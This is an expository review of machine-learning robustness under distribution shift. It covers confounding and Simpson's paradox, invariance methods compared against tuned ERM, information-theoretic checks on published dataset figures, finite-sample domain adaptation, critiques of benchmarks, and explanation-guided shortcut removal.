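In one simulation, the outcome rises with X inside every environment, but the mean of the hidden confounder U differs widely between environments. Linear regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope for X, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. IRM, GroupDRO and VREX (which penalises differences in loss between environments) produce similar errors.

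A version of the dose example shows how all four methods can fail together. Suppose that all patients in a hospital are equally sick, with a severity of −2 in one hospital and +2 in the other. As before, X = U + e and Y = X − 3U, so within each hospital an extra unit of dose raises recovery by 1. A predictor bX has the same average squared error in both hospitals:

4·(2 + b)² + (1 − b)²

This is smallest at b = −1.4, the slope ERM finds. VREX and GroupDRO choose the same slope because the errors in the two hospitals are equal for every b, so VREX has no difference to penalise and GroupDRO has no worse hospital to favour. The practical version of IRM also chooses −1.4, because the same multiple of the dose is best in both hospitals and it therefore adds no penalty.

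Reddy and colleagues recovered the right sign by adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, to the regression. In the dose example, the average dose in a hospital equals its severity, so a regression on the dose and the hospital's average dose gives them weights of 1 and −3. The table shows the error in a third hospital, where severity is 4 and doctors set doses in the same way.

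| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Slope −1.4 | 11.52 |
| Causal slope, 1 | 144 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | 0 |

The causal slope alone does worst, because it overestimates every patient's recovery by 12. The predictor that uses the hospital's average dose needs no outcomes from the new hospital, but it relies on doctors responding to severity as before. If they instead gave two units of the drug for each unit of severity, the average dose would be 8, and this predictor's error would also be 144.

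An average can't capture differences between patients in the same hospital. If severity also varied within each hospital with variance 1, the slope there would be −0.5, as in the original example. Correcting that slope would require a proxy for severity recorded for each patient, such as a blood test. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, adding a proxy for U improved predictions further, and a model given U itself did best.

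### Splitting up predictive information

Reddy and colleagues support their argument with a formula for the mutual information between the label Y and the prediction Ŷ. With Φ for the features a model extracts and E for the environment,

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½·[I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)]

The conditional informativeness, I(Φ; Y | E), is the information the features contain about the label within an environment. The residual, I(Φ; Y | Ŷ), is the information the features contain about the label that is missing from the prediction. The terms in brackets measure how much the features and labels differ between environments.

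They claim that the bracket is zero whenever a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and one of these also causes the other. A model should then learn the relation within each environment and use as much of it as possible. But for the case where X causes Y, the proof assumes I(Φ; E | Y) ≥ I(Φ; E), which is false in the X-ray example. With the marker as the only feature, I(Φ; E) is 0.531 bits and I(Φ; E | Y) is 0.358. Half of the bracket is 0.173 bits, which is all the information the marker provides about illness. The marker has no effect on illness in that example, but these figures would hardly change if it had a slight effect.

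The general formula still holds and explains the marker well. Within a hospital the marker carries no information, so a model that maximised conditional informativeness would not need it. But the formula covers only the environments in E and guarantees nothing about a hospital outside that set.

### Measurements on real tables

Reddy and colleagues measured how much eight real tabular datasets differ between environments. The last column of the table below is a check on their figures. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) must equal I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y), because both sums are the information the environment carries about X and Y together, so any three of the terms determine the fourth.

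| Dataset | I(X; E) | I(X; E given Y) | I(Y; E) | I(Y; E given X), reported | Implied by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
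| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The reported values of I(Y; E | X), which measures concept shift, can't be right for the first seven tables, because their labels are yes or no and such a label can carry at most one bit of information. The implied values are far smaller and similar in size to the other shifts. This quantity is hard to estimate from many features at once, which may explain the error.

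Concept shift probably exists in these tables, but the measurements don't show that it dominates or that a hidden confounder caused it. Two unrelated changes could produce the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list possible confounders, and its suggestions, such as state economic policy for the food stamps data, are plausible but untested.

They also compared methods on Nastl and Hardt's nested sets of features. XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and the multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) are both ERM methods. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

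| Method | New environment, causal features | New, arguably causal | New, all features | Original, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| VREX | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

For every method except IRM, most of the improvement over using only causal features came from adding the arguably causal ones. For IRM, nearly half of it did. Adding the remaining features reduced accuracy in the new environment for three of the five methods. Non-causal features therefore do not reliably improve robustness, though they seldom do much harm here.

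These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which makes the comparison unfair to IRM and VREX, because they need a well-chosen penalty and a random one can make them perform badly. Reddy and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with conditional informativeness minus the residual. This is unsurprising because, when the bracket is small, that difference is close to the information the predictions carry about the label.

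### A few labelled examples from the new environment

A hospital can often label some of its own cases before adopting a model. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge helps beyond what those labels provide. They analyze linear regression with many records from the old environment and few from the new one.

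One example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The old and new populations differ in skin tone, which changes one group of symptoms. Nobody knows whether the other group has changed too. One option is to train a model on the old records using only the causes, and another is to include the symptoms that may have changed. If those symptoms haven't changed, the second model is more accurate. Labelled cases from the new population are needed to choose between the two.

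The margin is the difference in error between the candidates in the new environment. No algorithm can reliably match the best candidate unless the margin exceeds log(M)/n, up to a constant, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled cases. With two candidates and 100 cases, log(M)/n is about 0.007. Ordinary cross-validation may need a margin of the order of 1/√n, which is 0.1 here, so Kostin and colleagues combine the candidates more carefully.

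Reaching an excess error of ε normally takes a number of new cases proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features. If the margin is large enough, causal knowledge can reduce this to a number proportional to d. For 20 features and an ε of 0.01, the number of new cases falls from 2,000 to 20, again ignoring constants. The result also requires enough old records to train each candidate well, and a limit on how far the features themselves have shifted.

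Kostin and colleagues prove that large shifts in the causal mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the environment has changed a lot. When the margin is small, the wrong candidate is only slightly worse than the right one, so choosing it does little harm. In the original dose example, the causal and confounded slopes have the same error when a is about 0.27, so a hospital in that position could use either without increasing its error.

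### Specialised methods against tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) had already reported that, for image classifiers, no specialised method it tested systematically outperformed ERM under equal conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so the paper introduced a shared test suite called DomainBed. The paper's ERM baseline also beat the best published results on average, even against the strongest competitor for each dataset.

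Later results qualify this finding. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on a dataset with four styles of picture, including artwork and product photographs. ERM's accuracy averaged 60.6% over the four styles. IRM and VREX, which are designed to find invariant relations, did worse, at 58.0% and 59.5%. CORAL, which aligns simple statistics of the features across environments, did slightly better, at 62.4%.

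The results are mixed partly because these benchmarks test different things. *OoD-Bench* (2022) separates shifts that introduce new kinds of input from shifts that change a correlation. Most benchmarks contain mainly one kind of shift, and methods that did well on one kind showed limitations on the other. For example, a cartoon of a dog tests whether a model recognises dogs in a new style, but not whether it had relied on grass in the background.

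Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) made this criticism more general in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* In many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original distribution are also more accurate on the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If relying on a shortcut raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the new one, this pattern should break down. They prove that a valid test of reliance on spurious correlations should not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. Most current benchmarks do show one.

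The criticism explains why these benchmarks can't show the value of removing a shortcut, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common outside benchmarks. A set of pictures from four sources with no reversed correlation may be a poor test of shortcut learning but still a fair sample of the data a deployed model will receive.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harm inside the existing benchmarks. Suppose 80% of the new pictures are ordinary and a shortcut gives the wrong answer on the other 20%. A model that scores 90% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the others averages 82%, while a model that scores 95% and 40% averages 84%. The second model looks more robust, although it does worse on the pictures that test robustness.

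Their method, OODSelect, searches for subsets of the test data where higher accuracy on the original distribution goes with lower accuracy on the new one. Salaudeen and colleagues report finding such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. A search like this will turn up some examples by chance, but the subsets are large and their pictures have recognisable things in common, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. This is the best evidence that natural benchmarks contain harmful correlations, which averages hide.

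### Training a model on explanations

Explanation-guided learning methods use outlines of the object in each training picture to discourage a model from relying on anything else. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared several of these methods on pictures of clothes against unrelated photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture, and it matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. These shifts are constructed, but the test included a version with no shortcut, which most constructed benchmarks omit.

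Some methods change the data. The most successful of these also trains the model on copies of the images that show only the object. Other methods change the loss, penalising the model if a map of the pixels that influence its prediction extends outside the object's outline.

No method produced a noteworthy improvement when there was no shortcut. With a shortcut, gains were small when the correlation was weak, and clearest when it was strong and the outline could separate the shortcut from the object. Object-only copies raised accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 points on average, but helped less with the tint, which also covers the object. Penalising the maps gained at most 1.6 points, even though the maps came to match the outlines much better, so a map that matches the outline well is poor evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

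Several of the gains came with lower accuracy on pictures that still had the training correlation, as expected when a model stops using a useful clue. The gains are also optimistic estimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test, which someone preparing for an unknown shift couldn't do.

### Why constructed benchmarks show larger gains

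The size of the shift explains much of the difference. Suppose a core feature matches the label in 85% of examples in every environment, and a shortcut matches it in 95% of the training examples. A model trained on both will rely on the shortcut when the two conflict.

| Shortcut matches the label in the new environment | Model that follows the shortcut | Model that uses only the core | Gain from removing the shortcut |
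|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | +35 points |
| 10% | 10% | 85% | +75 points |

Coloured digits belong in the last row because their makers reversed the correlation for the test. Natural shifts are often closer to the first rows. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a satellite-image benchmark in which the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions. The test images were taken some years after the training images, so the correlation between region and label does not reverse.

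*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same dependence on correlation strength in medical data. When researchers planted correlations of different strengths and flipped them in the test environment, specialised methods significantly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases ERM did worse than chance, and the specialised methods still performed far below a model trained without the planted correlation.

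Constructed benchmarks also make the repair easier because their makers know the shortcut and can edit it exactly. In Alavi's experiments, much of the gain disappeared when an image generator had to make the edits. The core feature in these benchmarks is also usually reliable and keeps its relation to the label. In a new hospital, the patients, equipment and definitions of illness may all differ, and removing one shortcut corrects only part of the resulting error.

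Gains under natural shifts are possible if the suspected shortcut changes. For example, Feder and colleagues' edited clinical notes improved results on records from other sources. If the shortcut is known, a few hundred labelled examples from the new environment can show which row of the table applies. With 400 examples, an observed match rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish a mild shift from a reversal before paying for a new training set.
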